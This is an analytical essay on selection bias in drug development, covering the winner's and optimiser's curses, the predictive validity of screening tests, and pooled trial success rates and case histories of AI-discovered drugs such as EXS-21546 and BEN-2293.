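Companies use Phase 2 results to decide whether to run a Phase 3 trial and how large to make it, so an overestimate can lead them to run a trial they should have skipped or to make it too small. If Phase 2 overstated the effect by a factor of 1.7, a Phase 3 trial planned to have a 90% chance of success really has about a 48% chance. *Optimal designs for phase II/III drug development programs* puts the failure rate in Phase 3 at about 45%. The winner's curse probably accounts for some of these failures, but a drug can also do worse in Phase 3 for other reasons. For example, Phase 3 patients are usually a more varied group, which can weaken the effect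 (*Probability of Success under Population Shift for Phase III Trial Planning*, 2026). Some statisticians therefore multiply the Phase 2 effect by a retention factor below one before they plan the next trial.

Selection bias can also persist when a company tries several doses in early patients, picks the one with the best response, and then pools those patients' results with results from new patients at that dose. The fraction of the bias that remains equals the early patients' share of the pooled total, according to *A Utility Score Framework for Dose Optimization Studies with Binary Efficacy-Safety Endpoints* (2026). With 50 early patients on the chosen dose and 150 later ones, a quarter of the bias remains.

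The new patients' results don't have this bias if the company analyses them separately. *Combined assessment of early and late‐phase outcomes in orphan drug development* warns that treating good Phase 2 and Phase 3 results as reinforcing each other brings the bias back, because nobody would have run the Phase 3 trial if Phase 2 had gone badly. Reviewers may be tempted to do this in rare diseases, where both trials are small.

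### The best of a long list

The winner's curse affects any result that passes a threshold. A closely related bias appears when a company ranks many candidates and takes the top one. Smith and Winkler (2006) named it in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper about business decisions. In their example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and an analyst makes an unbiased estimate of each, with random errors that have a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount.

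If the options really differ, the disappointment is smaller, because the option chosen is often truly the best. But it falls more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figures for three options, each better than the next by one standard deviation of the errors. The expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported, even though the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time.

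The bias grows with the length of the list. If every candidate is equally useless and the scores are pure noise, the best of 30 will score about 2.0 standard deviations above the average, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of a million about 4.9. AI design makes lists much longer. Boltz-2 needs a thousandth of the computing time of a physics-based calculation, so a company can score a million molecules in the time it would have taken to score a thousand.

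Smith and Winkler recommend shrinkage here as well, and call it "disciplined skepticism". Developers of AI systems have begun to apply it to their own optimisation loops. *SAGE* (2026) describes an AI agent that improves another system's instructions by testing several versions in each cycle and keeping the one with the largest measured gain. The measured gains, chained together, came to 29.4%. Its developers call that figure optimistically biased because they used the same measurements to choose the winners and to estimate how good they were. The noise was also larger than the real differences between versions, so the correction was substantial.

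### When a better test beats a longer list

A longer list still has some value, because the top candidate is usually better than an average one, if not as good as its score. How much better depends on the test. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, built a model of drug discovery to compare the value of screening more candidates with the value of screening them better. It works as follows:

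1. There is a large population of candidates. Each has a true value, which is how well it would do in patients, and only those above a high bar would win approval.
2. A test gives every candidate a score. The correlation between the scores and the true values is the test's **predictive validity**. At 1 the test ranks the candidates perfectly, and at 0 it ranks them at random.
3. The company sets a threshold and takes forward only the candidates that score above it. A higher threshold requires more screening, since a company that wants a candidate from the top thousandth has to test about a thousand to find one.
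4. The company's success is the share of the candidates it takes forward that would win approval.

Scannell and Bosley assumed that the true values and the scores both follow a bell-shaped distribution, then varied the correlation between them, the threshold and the rarity of good candidates. Over much of the range they studied, increasing the correlation by 0.1 raised the success rate more than screening ten times as many candidates.

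Six years later, Scannell, Bosley and colleagues (2022) gave an example in *Predictive validity in drug discovery*. Suppose one candidate in a thousand is good enough, and a company screens 10,000 for each one it takes forward. If the test's correlation is 0.4, about 5% of the candidates the company takes forward will be good. Raising the correlation to 0.5 doubles that to 10%. If the correlation stayed at 0.4, the company would have to screen 40 times as many candidates to get the same improvement.

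The advantage is easiest to see in the top-scoring candidate. If scores and true values follow bell-shaped distributions, its expected true value is its score multiplied by the correlation between scores and true values, with the score and true value each measured in standard deviations above average.

| Candidates screened | Best score | True value if the correlation is 0.4 | True value if the correlation is 0.5 |
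|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.30 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.54 | 1.93 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 1.95 | 2.43 |

The best of 1,000 candidates on the better test beats the best of 10,000 on the worse one, and the best of 10,000 on the better test is almost level with the best of a million on the worse one. The gap between the score and the true value, known as the optimiser's curse, also widens further down the table, so a company that took the scores literally would be more disappointed the more candidates it screened.

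If the correlation is close to zero, extra screening achieves almost nothing. Scannell and Bosley conclude that speeding up a poor test does little good, and that speeding up a good one makes sense only if it stays about as good.

Adding tests can help, but it may not make up for each test being less accurate. In one of their comparisons, a tenth of the candidates are good and each test passes the top tenth. With a single test that has a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome in patients, a company screens 14 candidates for each good one it finds. With two tests at 0.7 it screens 33, and with three at 0.6 it screens 70. A second test can even lower the success rate if it correlates strongly with the first but weakly with the outcome in patients. Two toxicity networks trained on the same data could easily be such a pair.

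Companies can also misjudge a test because they usually compare it with the next stage rather than with the final outcome. A discovery team's molecules may keep passing animal studies because the team's own test and the animal studies select for the same irrelevant traits, in which case the success will stop when the drugs reach patients. The high Phase 1 success rates that Roland found for AI-enabled programmes are open to the same doubt, because they are good evidence that the molecules are tolerable but weak evidence that they will work.

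In the early 1930s, Gerhard Domagk found the first sulfa drug by testing perhaps a few hundred dyes, partly in infected mice. Around 2000, companies looking for new antibiotics screened collections of up to ten million compounds against isolated bacterial proteins. GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 such campaigns and found no broad-spectrum candidate worth testing in people. In Scannell and colleagues' calculations, the best of 200 compounds on a test with a correlation of 0.8 is more likely to work than the best of ten million on a test with a correlation of 0.2. They think many compounds that hit the isolated proteins could not get into living bacteria, whereas a drug that cured an infected mouse had already done so.

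Those correlations are illustrative, since nobody measured them at the time. Scannell and colleagues also concede that the later companies had a harder task, because they wanted drugs that would kill many kinds of bacteria.

Scannell and Bosley hypothesize more broadly that when a test predicts well, it leads to good drugs, the disease becomes treatable, and research moves to diseases with worse tests. This could help explain why the cost of each new drug doubled about every nine years between 1950 and 2010 while laboratory technology improved enormously. Scannell and Singh (2025) restated the argument in *The predictive validity crisis*, a trade-press article. The argument is plausible but hard to test without a record of how well the old tests predicted. Scannell has disclosed that he sold consulting services to firms that market screening and disease models, which gives him a commercial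 interest in the subject.

### Why companies rarely know how good their tests are

To measure a test's predictive validity directly, a company would need to give patients a representative sample of candidates, including those that did badly on the test. No company will do this, and for most candidates it would be unethical, so patients receive only the drugs that passed.

A test looks less predictive than it is when judged only on the drugs that passed it. Suppose its scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome across all candidates. Among the top-scoring tenth, the correlation is only about 0.23 because their scores are fairly similar. A company that looked only at the drugs it took into trials might conclude that a useful test was nearly worthless.

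Even with a representative sample, it would take about 500 drugs with known outcomes to distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.4 with 80% power. Most companies won't test that many drugs in people even over decades, yet in the example above the difference between those two correlations doubled the success rate.

Scannell and colleagues think that companies can still do better than guess. In fields with plenty of old drugs, a laboratory can check whether a test correctly ranks drugs with known results. In other fields, they suggest that experts score the test on how well it reproduces the human disease, whether it measures what the trial will measure, how carefully the laboratory does the experiments, and which patients and treatments the results should apply to. They prefer a numerical estimate with a range, such as a correlation of 0.7 (range 0.4 to 0.8), to a mark out of five. Tailoring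 the criteria to Alzheimer's disease would take an expert several weeks, and scoring each rodent model would take another week or two.

Such a review could have raised doubts about tirilazad, a failed stroke drug. In the published animal studies, researchers gave it a median of 10 minutes after the stroke began, while patients in the human trials received it after a median of five hours. Companies don't seem to ask these questions routinely. Scannell and colleagues cite a review of 28 brochures that companies gave investigators before Phase 1, in which fewer than a third contained any attempt to justify the choice of animal model.

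### What an interim check is worth

Scannell and Bosley's results apply to the early stages, where at most one candidate in ten is good. By Phase 2, good candidates are more common, and the value of another check depends on more ordinary calculations.

Suppose a company has 100 candidates ready for Phase 2, of which 30 would work. It could first run a mechanistic check, such as measuring in a few patients whether each drug reaches and blocks its target. Suppose this check passes 90% of the drugs that would work and rejects half of those that wouldn't.

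| | Would work | Would not work | Total | Share that would work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 30 | 70 | 100 | 30% |
| Pass | 27 | 35 | 62 | 44% |
| Fail | 3 | 35 | 38 | 8% |

The company avoids 38 trials and loses three good drugs. If each check costs t, each trial costs C and a working drug is worth V before subtracting the cost of its trial, the check pays for itself as long as

100t < 38C − 3V

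or t < 0.38C − 0.03V. If the lost drugs had no value, the company could spend up to 38% of the cost of a trial on each check. If a working drug is worth five times as much as a trial costs, the limit is 23%, and at ten times it is 8%. Above about 12.7 times, the company should not use the check even if it is free, because the three lost drugs are worth more than the 38 trials it saves. With trials at $30 million each, that point comes when a working drug is worth $380 million.

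Many successful drugs are worth more than that, so a company with enough money and patients to test all 100 candidates could reasonably skip this check. It would do better with a check that rejected fewer good drugs, even if more bad ones got through.

The answer changes if the number of trials is limited, say to 62. Without the check, the company would choose 62 candidates at random and find between 18 and 19 working drugs. With the check, it would find 27. Rejecting three good drugs matters less here, because better-than-average candidates take their places in the trials. But the company needs 38 more candidates to choose from. Scannell and colleagues put the cost of delivering one candidate to Phase 1 at roughly $100 million, including failures along the way. At that price the extra candidates cost $3.8 billion, and even a free check pays only if a working drug is worth more than about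 $450 million. If AI cut the price of a candidate to $20 million, that threshold would fall to about $90 million. Interim checks therefore become more valuable as design gets cheaper, provided that trials stay expensive.

These calculations depend on the two pass rates, which companies seldom know for their own checks. Passing the check multiplies the odds that a candidate works by the ratio of those rates, 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. That is a useful gain when 30% of candidates work, because the share rises to about 44% among those that pass. If only one candidate in a thousand works, the same check raises the share to just under two in a thousand.

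A check that is good enough for choosing drugs may be a poor way to monitor the model that designs them, for the same reason that an unreliable Phase 2 trial is. If the share of drugs that work falls from 30% to 20%, the share that pass this check falls only from 62% to 58%. The company would need about 1,170 checks to detect that drop, compared with about 150 trials if the trials always gave the right answer, although the check results would arrive years sooner.

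### When the designer aims at the test

In Scannell and Bosley's model, screening more candidates never makes the chosen one worse, because the correlation stays the same however hard the company searches. That may be roughly true for a fixed library of compounds, but a generative model creates new molecules optimized to score well. If the scoring model overrates some kinds of molecule, the generator can produce more of them.

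A rare flaw in a scoring model can spoil the selection when a company screens many molecules. Suppose the model's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the true outcome, except that one molecule in 10,000 has an odd structure that gives it a score six standard deviations above average, whatever its real quality. If the company screens 200 molecules, there is only a 2% chance that any of them has the odd structure. If it screens a million, about a hundred will have it. Those will take the top hundred places, since the best ordinary molecules will score about 4.9 standard deviations above average, and the company will be choosing among them at random. The correlation across all the molecules would still be 0.499, so a conventional validation study would almost certainly miss the problem. A generator that learns to make the odd structure could cause the same problem with far fewer than a million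 molecules.

Shrinkage doesn't solve this, because the formula assumes that errors are equally likely in either direction and are more common among high scorers only by luck. Here the high scores are systematically wrong, and running the same scoring model again would give the same scores.

How often this happens in drug design is uncertain, and the danger is probably greatest for predictions that nobody has checked in a laboratory. A laboratory that made the top hundred molecules and measured their binding would soon find that the scores were wrong, because the odd structures that raise the software's score don't improve binding to the real protein. But newer design platforms feed laboratory results back into the generator. Over many rounds, the generator could learn to produce molecules that do well on the laboratory test too, even where that test doesn't reflect what happens in a patient.

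## Pooled trial records of AI-discovered drugs

Learning whether AI-designed molecules do as well in patients as on laboratory tests requires counting trial results, and three groups have published counts. They cover different sets of drugs, and the two that give numbers each include ten or fewer finished Phase 2 trials.

### The first count

Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, searched the pipelines of more than 100 biotechs built around AI from the start. They found 75 molecules that had entered human trials since 2015. By December 2023, 24 of the molecules had completed Phase 1, 21 of them successfully. Ten had completed Phase 2, four of them successfully.

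The success rates are therefore 88% in Phase 1 (95% confidence interval 68% to 97%) and 40% in Phase 2 (95% confidence interval 12% to 74%).

Jayatunga and colleagues compared their Phase 1 success rate with historical averages of about 40% to 65%. Their interval lies just above that range, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. If the true rate were 65%, 24 drugs would produce 21 or more successes only about 1% of the time. But if the search had missed a single failed drug, the count would be 21 of 25 and the interval would start at 64%, overlapping the historical range. With five missed failures, it would start at 53%.

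The Phase 2 interval is so wide that the true success rate could be half the 28% that Citeline reports for the whole industry, or double it. Ten results are enough to reject the claims that AI-discovered drugs almost always pass Phase 2 or that they almost never do, but little else.

Many later articles rely on the same 34 results. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports an analysis by the data company PitchBook that gives the same percentages and also mentions just ten completed trials. Reviews of cancer drugs, kidney disease and drug design also repeat the figures. A reader who sees them in several places could easily mistake them for separate findings.

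### Two later counts

Roland's comparison for the IQVIA Institute, the research arm of a company that runs clinical trials, is better designed. The institute verified that each programme had used AI, and it compared AI-enabled programmes at small companies with other programmes at companies of similar size. Over the most recent three years, 75% of the AI-enabled programmes passed Phase 1, which Roland calls a substantial advantage. In Phase 2 they did about as well as their peers. Too few had finished Phase 3 to analyse.

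Roland's summary omits the number of programmes and the comparison group's rate. The interval around the 75% would be 59% to 87% if it came from 30 successes in 40 programmes, and 65% to 83% if it came from 75 in 100. The 75% is lower than Jayatunga and colleagues' 88% but doesn't contradict it, because a true rate of 75% would produce 21 or more successes in 24 about one time in nine. Success rates across the industry were the same as the year before.

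*Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, an abstract by Haque, Sai-Palm and colleagues for the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO), gives the newest count. Its main results are quoted in IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026). By 1 December 2025, 117 AI-enabled drugs from 63 companies had entered trials. Of these, 60 had completed Phase 1 and 8 had completed Phase 2.

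A drug can complete Phase 2 without helping anyone, so the abstract's figures show how far these drugs have got but can't be turned into a success rate. Many of the 57 drugs that hadn't completed Phase 1 were presumably still in it, so the 51% completion rate (60 of 117) isn't evidence of a poor Phase 1 record. IntuitionLabs cites the abstract among its evidence that AI-discovered drugs fail in trials about as often as other drugs, but completion counts can't support that claim.

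Haque and colleagues also found fewer drugs that had completed Phase 2 (eight) than Jayatunga and colleagues had found two years earlier (ten), even though the later list was more than 50% longer. The number of drugs that have completed Phase 2 can't fall over time, so the two groups must have counted different drugs or applied different rules.

| | Jayatunga and colleagues | Roland | Haque and colleagues |
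|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs covered | 75 molecules from AI-native biotechs | AI-enabled programmes at small companies, with the AI use verified | 117 AI-enabled drugs from 63 companies |
| Period | 2015 to December 2023 | Most recent three years | Up to 1 December 2025 |
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 succeeded | 75% succeeded | 60 completed |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 succeeded | About the same as peers | 8 completed |
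| Comparison group | Historical averages | Programmes without AI at similar companies | None |

### What counts as AI-discovered

No official list of AI-discovered drugs exists. According to IntuitionLabs, neither the American trial registry nor the FDA's approval records have a category for them, so each group that counts them has to write its own rules. Haque and colleagues used the broad term "AI-enabled", which can include drugs where software only sped up an existing process. According to *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine*, Jayatunga and colleagues counted small molecules, biological drugs and vaccines that AI had discovered, drugs against targets that AI had found, and old drugs for which AI had suggested a new use.

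The totals differ widely as a result. IntuitionLabs quotes the industry tracker Medspark, which counted more than 173 AI-designed programmes in early 2026, up from roughly two dozen in late 2023. Yet *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that 67 of Jayatunga and colleagues' molecules were still in trials in 2023. Medspark's figures suggest that the field grew sevenfold in about two years, but much of that growth could come from the definition used.

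Old drugs repurposed for new uses are a particular problem for the Phase 1 rate because researchers have usually tested them in people already, so they are unlikely to fail on safety. *Clinical Potential of AI in Drug Discovery and Development*, a trade summary of Jayatunga and colleagues' study, reports that repurposed drugs made up about 15% of the AI pipeline by 2023 but dominated it before 2020. The oldest entrants have had the most time to finish, so repurposed drugs may well be over-represented among the 24 that completed Phase 1. If six of the 24 were repurposed and all six passed, the new molecules would have a record of 15 out of 18, or 83%, with an interval from 59% to 96%, which includes the upper end of the historical range.

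Companies also largely classify themselves, and Niazi warns that much of the outcome data in the 2024 study came from company announcements instead of independent registries. A company raising money has a reason to stress its AI, but less reason after a failure. When an early AI-designed drug failed, the chief executive of the company that designed it said the company's partner had made the clinical decisions.

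Companies do not always have an incentive to call their drugs AI-discovered. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* lists zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug now under FDA review, as the closest to approval. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and its head of research told PharmaVoice that "first AI-approved drug" was not the term he would use. Zasocitinib has passed Phase 3, but if it is not counted as AI-discovered, the pooled record still contains almost no Phase 3 results.

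IQVIA's verification corrects for companies that exaggerate their use of AI. It may do less to correct for failed programmes that nobody labelled as AI, because researchers can only verify programmes they know about.

### Drugs that companies stopped for business reasons

A company may abandon a drug because it runs out of money or changes its priorities. According to the trade summary of Jayatunga and colleagues' study, several of the Phase 2 discontinuations had such non-technical causes. The summary gives no number, but if "several" means three of the six failures, the Phase 2 success rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%.

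| Treatment of the three drugs | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 4 of 10, or 40% | 12% to 74% |
| Leave them out | 4 of 7, or 57% | 18% to 90% |
| Assume they would have succeeded | 7 of 10, or 70% | 35% to 93% |

Leaving out trials abandoned for business reasons seems reasonable for judging the science, because they don't show whether the drug worked. But industry averages generally measure whether a drug moved on to the next phase, whatever the reason it stopped. Excluding these trials from the AI group alone would make its success rate look better by comparison, so the 40% is the fairer figure to compare with industry averages.

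The reason a company gives for dropping a drug may also be incomplete. In October 2025, as part of a $1.5 billion cost-cutting programme, Bristol Myers Squibb dropped a drug designed by the AI company Exscientia. Companies that cut costs still choose which drugs to drop, and they are more likely to keep one with impressive early data. The last row of the table is therefore much too favourable.

### Trials that had not finished

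A success rate based on finished trials holds for all trials only if the unfinished ones turn out the same way. In a fast-growing field, it can be badly off. Jayatunga and colleagues found that the number of AI-discovered molecules in trials was growing by more than 60% a year. If entries grow at that rate, about three in five of all drugs ever to enter trials entered in the last two years, so drugs that produce quick results make up most of the finished group.

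Suppose 30% of drugs succeed in Phase 2 and the number of trials started grows 60% a year. If companies report successes after two years but take three years to write off failures, because they leave disappointing drugs in the pipeline for a while, the success rate among finished trials at any moment would be 41%. If failures came out a year sooner than successes instead, perhaps because companies stopped hopeless trials early, the rate would be 21%, even though the drugs are equally good in both cases.

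Early trial records can look too bad because toxicity can end a Phase 1 trial within weeks, or too good because companies tend to announce good results faster than bad ones. It isn't clear which pattern is more common. The remedy is to take every drug that entered a phase in a given year and wait until each has passed or stopped. For AI-discovered drugs that entered Phase 2 in 2025, that will probably take until near the end of the decade.

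### Known targets and the choice of comparison

Jayatunga and colleagues themselves suggest that AI companies did well in Phase 1 partly because they chose well-validated targets. A new drug is less likely to be unexpectedly toxic if earlier drugs have blocked the same protein in thousands of people without much harm. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an argument by Bender and colleagues that most AI-derived programmes work on established biology and chemistry of this sort.

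Conventional companies also favour known targets. *AI in Drug R&D* (Shaywitz, 2026) cites an analysis by Daphne Koller, founder of the AI drug company insitro. It found that 37 targets accounted for about a quarter of the drug–target pairs in the industry's 2024 pipeline, with more than 50 drugs aimed at each. The bias therefore depends on how much more the AI companies favour known targets, which is hard to establish from outside. BCG's *AI Drug Discovery*, an earlier study of 24 AI-native companies, found detailed target information for only about a quarter of the programmes.

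If AI companies do favour known targets, their Phase 2 record is less impressive. Shaywitz notes that a drug is substantially more likely to work when there is strong evidence that its target drives the disease, so these companies should have beaten the average in Phase 2 as well. Matching it would be slightly disappointing, though ten results are too few to conclude much.

The comparison also depends on the baseline. Jayatunga and colleagues used a historical Phase 2 range of 30% to 40% and called their 40% comparable. PitchBook compared the same 40% with an industry average of 29% and called it better. That claim is premature, because with a true rate of 29%, ten drugs would produce four or more successes about a third of the time. For Phase 1, the FDA's public guide says about 70% of drugs move on. That rate is higher than the historical range in the 2024 study and falls inside the interval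 for the AI-discovered drugs.

Historical averages mostly describe older drugs, often from larger companies. A large company with dozens of programmes can drop a well-tolerated drug after Phase 1 because it has a better one, whereas a small company with a single drug will usually carry on if it can. This would raise the Phase 1 rate at small companies whether or not they used AI. Roland's comparison removes much of the problem by matching companies on size, but the matched companies may still differ in funding. Primack and Rychlewski cite PitchBook's estimate that venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into AI biopharma this decade, so AI companies may have been able to afford Phase 2 trials that their peers could not.

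Some biases work against the AI group. About half of the AI-discovered molecules in Phases 1 and 2 were cancer drugs, and by one estimate cancer drugs have less than a 5% chance of getting through all three phases. If success rates have fallen over the past decade, as Citeline reports, older averages are also too high a benchmark.

Together, the biases probably favour the AI group in Phase 1, though Roland's better-matched comparison suggests that at least part of the group's advantage is real. The AI group has no advantage in Phase 2.

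### Why Phase 1 can improve while Phase 2 does not

Phase 1 mainly tests how the molecule behaves in the body, while Phase 2 tests whether biologists or their software were right about the disease. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* uses this distinction to interpret the 2024 figures as a sign that AI makes molecules that behave well in the body but has not made the choice of target less risky.

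AI has had far more opportunity to learn about molecules than about targets. Shaywitz notes that public databases contain more than a million compounds known to act on some biological target, while only thousands of drugs have ever reached the market. Testing a molecule also takes days, while testing a target takes years. Koller argues that the industry has become good at making molecules, but often for the wrong targets.

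The phases don't separate the two questions completely. Blocking some proteins is harmful in itself, so a bad target can make a drug fail in Phase 1. A drug can also fail in Phase 2 against a good target because too little of it reaches the diseased tissue, or because the trial was poorly designed. PitchBook suggests that the high Phase 1 rate may reflect better target selection. That may be part of the explanation, but better targets should mainly raise the Phase 2 rate.

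Better molecules can do little to raise Phase 2 success rates when the chosen targets often don't matter in the disease. Suppose companies choose a target that matters 40% of the time, and 80% of their molecules act on the target well enough to help. Then 32% of the drugs will work. If AI raised the 80% to 95%, 38% of the drugs would work, and even perfect molecules would raise that only to 40%. By the formula used earlier, detecting the improvement from 32% to 38% would take nearly 500 Phase 2 results.

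A flat Phase 2 success rate is therefore compatible with large improvements in molecule design, and it is even weaker evidence about the models that choose targets. Jayatunga and colleagues sorted their molecules by how AI had contributed, but the categories overlapped, and ten Phase 2 results across five categories average about two each. The pooled record still contains almost no outcome data on target choice, the most opaque step in the process.

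### Whether better Phase 1 survival means more drugs

Optimists point out that a drug has to pass every phase, so a higher success rate in Phase 1 should get more drugs through all the phases even if later success rates stay the same. Jayatunga and colleagues combined their Phase 1 and Phase 2 success rates for AI-discovered drugs with the historical rate for Phase 3 and estimated that AI could double the productivity of drug research.

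That estimate depends heavily on the baseline. A Phase 1 success rate of 88% is 2.2 times the low historical figure of 40%, but only 1.35 times the high one of 65%. If later phases are unchanged, output doubles only if the old Phase 1 rate was 44% or less. From a baseline of 65%, even a perfect Phase 1 record would raise output by only 54%, and Roland's 75% would raise it by 15%.

Optimists also have to assume that the additional drugs passing Phase 1 are as likely to work as the rest. Roland argues that if AI were just getting weak drugs through Phase 1, the Phase 2 success rate would have dropped, and it hasn't. The reasoning is sound, but the sample may be too small to show a drop. If AI raised the Phase 1 success rate from 50% to 75% and none of the additional drugs worked, a Phase 2 rate of 30% would fall to 20%, and detecting that takes about 150 results.

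If the extra drugs that pass Phase 1 are as good as the others, a higher Phase 1 pass rate produces more successful drugs but also requires more Phase 2 trials. The table starts with 100 drugs entering Phase 1 and assumes that 55% of those reaching Phase 3 succeed there.

| | Enter Phase 2 | Enter Phase 3 | Succeed in Phase 3 | Phase 2 trials per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 rate 50%, Phase 2 rate 30% | 50 | 15 | 8 | 6.1 |
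| Phase 1 rate rises to 87.5% | 88 | 26 | 14 | 6.1 |
| Phase 2 rate rises to 52.5% instead | 50 | 26 | 14 | 3.5 |

The same proportional improvement in either phase yields the same number of drugs, but improving Phase 1 requires 75% more Phase 2 trials. In the *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* paper that Primack and Rychlewski summarised, Shaywitz and his co-authors modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success across drug development and found that improving clinical success, especially around Phase 2, had the greatest effect.

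*The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) compares Phase 2 to a toll booth with one slow lane. If money or patients limit the number of Phase 2 trials to 50, the higher Phase 1 success rate adds no drugs, but the company needs only 57 candidates to fill those places instead of 100. At Scannell and colleagues' $100 million a candidate, that saves about $4.3 billion, which is a strong point in the optimists' favour. The saving shrinks as AI makes candidates cheaper, and at $20 million each it would fall below $900 million.

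### Approvals so far

As of December 2026, the FDA has approved no AI-discovered drug. IntuitionLabs counted none in October, and AIAIAI.FYI counted none when it last checked its tracker on 18 November. The FDA's decision on zasocitinib is due in early 2027.

Arguably one AI-discovered drug has been approved, if the definition is as broad as Jayatunga and colleagues', which includes repurposed drugs. In early 2020, the AI company BenevolentAI proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for Covid-19, and the FDA approved it for that use in 2022.

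The absence of new molecules among the approvals is weak evidence against AI design. The drug usually described as the first AI-designed molecule in human trials started Phase 1 in January 2020, and successful drugs have taken an average of 10.5 years from Phase 1 to approval. Haque and colleagues found that AI companies took a median of 6.5 years from founding to reach Phase 1. At those speeds, a typical AI company would win its first approval about 17 years after its founding.

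## Case histories: when each error was found, and whether its cause was

Individual trials sometimes show why a drug failed, which pooled counts don't. The table covers six AI-discovered drugs that companies dropped between 2022 and 2025. They are among the best-known failures, so they aren't a representative sample.

| Drug and company | What the AI contributed | Intended mechanism | First dose to stopping | Check that stopped it | Likely fault |
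|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSP-1181 (Exscientia and Sumitomo) | Molecule | Stimulate a serotonin receptor to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder | January 2020 to January 2022: 24 months | Phase 1 trial | Unknown |
| EXS-21546 (Exscientia and Evotec) | Molecule | Block the A2A receptor so that immune cells attack tumours | December 2020 to October 2023: 34 months | Modelling based on early human and laboratory data | Dose: too little room between useful and harmful |
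| BEN-2293 (BenevolentAI) | Accounts differ on whether it chose the target | Block Trk receptors in the skin to relieve eczema | October 2020 to April 2023: 30 months | Phase 2a trial | Probably the target |
| REC-994 (Recursion) | Matched an existing compound to the disease | Neutralise a reactive form of oxygen in abnormal brain vessels | March 2022 to May 2025: 38 months in patients, over 4 years including volunteers | Extension of a Phase 2 trial | Unknown |
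| VRG50635 (Verge Genomics) | Target | Block the enzyme PIKfyve to help nerve cells clear toxic proteins in ALS | 2022 to December 2025: about 3 years | Efficacy analysis in a Phase 1b trial | Target or theory of the disease |
| SGR-2921 (Schrödinger) | Molecule, mainly through physics-based simulation | Block CDC7, an enzyme that leukaemia cells use to copy their DNA | Late 2023 to August 2025: about 2 years | Two deaths in Phase 1 | Toxicity, from either the molecule or the target |

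The dates are approximate. Most of the end dates are the dates of public announcements, and the companies may have decided earlier. The lags leave out the design work and animal tests before the first dose, which is partly why they are shorter than the six years in the earlier calculations.

### A molecule that met its brief

Exscientia designed EXS-21546 with the German company Evotec to help the immune system attack tumours. Some tumours produce a lot of adenosine, a small molecule that quiets immune cells by binding to their A2A receptors. The drug blocks those receptors.

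The first trial looked like a success for the company's AI platform. According to 1stOncology's *Evotec's partner Exscientia reports topline data from EXS-21546 phase 1A study* (2022), a reprint of the announcement, 60 healthy men took part. To check the drug's mechanism, researchers measured a chemical signal that A2A receptors control inside immune cells. The drug passed this check, since higher doses suppressed the signal more and two doses a day kept it suppressed. The amount of drug in the men's blood also matched the company's predictions.

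The one warning came from the group of eight that took repeated doses, in which one man had a severe rise in liver enzymes three days after finishing two weeks of dosing. The rise went away without treatment, and Exscientia planned to try higher doses in cancer patients.

In October 2023, Exscientia announced that it was winding down the trial in patients. It now believed that the drug had to block most of the receptors for a long time, and another company's recent results supported this view. Its modelling suggested that it would be hard to reach a suitable therapeutic index, the gap between the dose that helps and the dose that harms, with EXS-21546. Only six of a planned 110 patients had enrolled, according to *EXS21546*, a page in Larvol's commercial trial database.

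So the software had produced the molecule that Exscientia asked for, but the company had probably set its requirements too low. Balancing safety and efficacy had also been difficult with other A2A drugs, according to pharmaphorum's *Exscientia trims pipeline to focus on top cancer prospects*, and Exscientia had already designed backup molecules with better properties. The company told the trade magazine GEN that it still believed in the target, and six patients were far too few to show that it was wrong.

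Andrew Hopkins, then Exscientia's chief executive, said in Endpoints News' *After years of hype, the first AI-designed drugs fall short* that better molecules were not enough to improve the odds in trials. He said the company also needed "better translational models", meaning better ways to predict from laboratory work what a drug will do in patients.

### Two trials that put a target in doubt

BenevolentAI tested its eczema ointment, BEN-2293, in a placebo-controlled trial. In the main part of the trial, 49 adults used the ointment twice a day for 28 days and 42 used a placebo. BenevolentAI (2023) began its announcement by saying that the trial had met its primary endpoint, which was safety. The drug failed on both measures of benefit, itch and the extent and severity of the eczema. A trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations between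 the groups, so the result makes a large benefit unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a small one.

The company pointed to signs of benefit in patients with eczema on more than a fifth of their skin. Several of these analyses gave p-values between 0.02 and 0.05. That is weak evidence when it comes from a second look at a failed trial, because there are many ways to divide 91 patients into subgroups and some will favour the drug by luck.

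An earlier promising result had misled the company. According to Fierce Biotech's *BenevolentAI, cruel R&D*, the company had continued development because a Phase 1b trial showed "a trend towards a clinically meaningful effect". That trial was probably the first part of the same study, in which only 24 people used the ointment and eight used the placebo.

The best public evidence on the cause is the Health Research Authority's summary for participants, *Safety, Tolerability, PK and Efficacy of BEN2293 in mild-moderate AD*. Skin biopsies showed that patients had absorbed the drug well. Biological markers of the disease improved slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. The summary doesn't include a measurement of whether the drug blocked the Trk receptors. If it did, those receptors probably matter little in eczema; otherwise, the trial never tested whether blocking them helps. The first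 explanation is more likely, since a potent inhibitor that soaks into the skin should block at least some of its targets.

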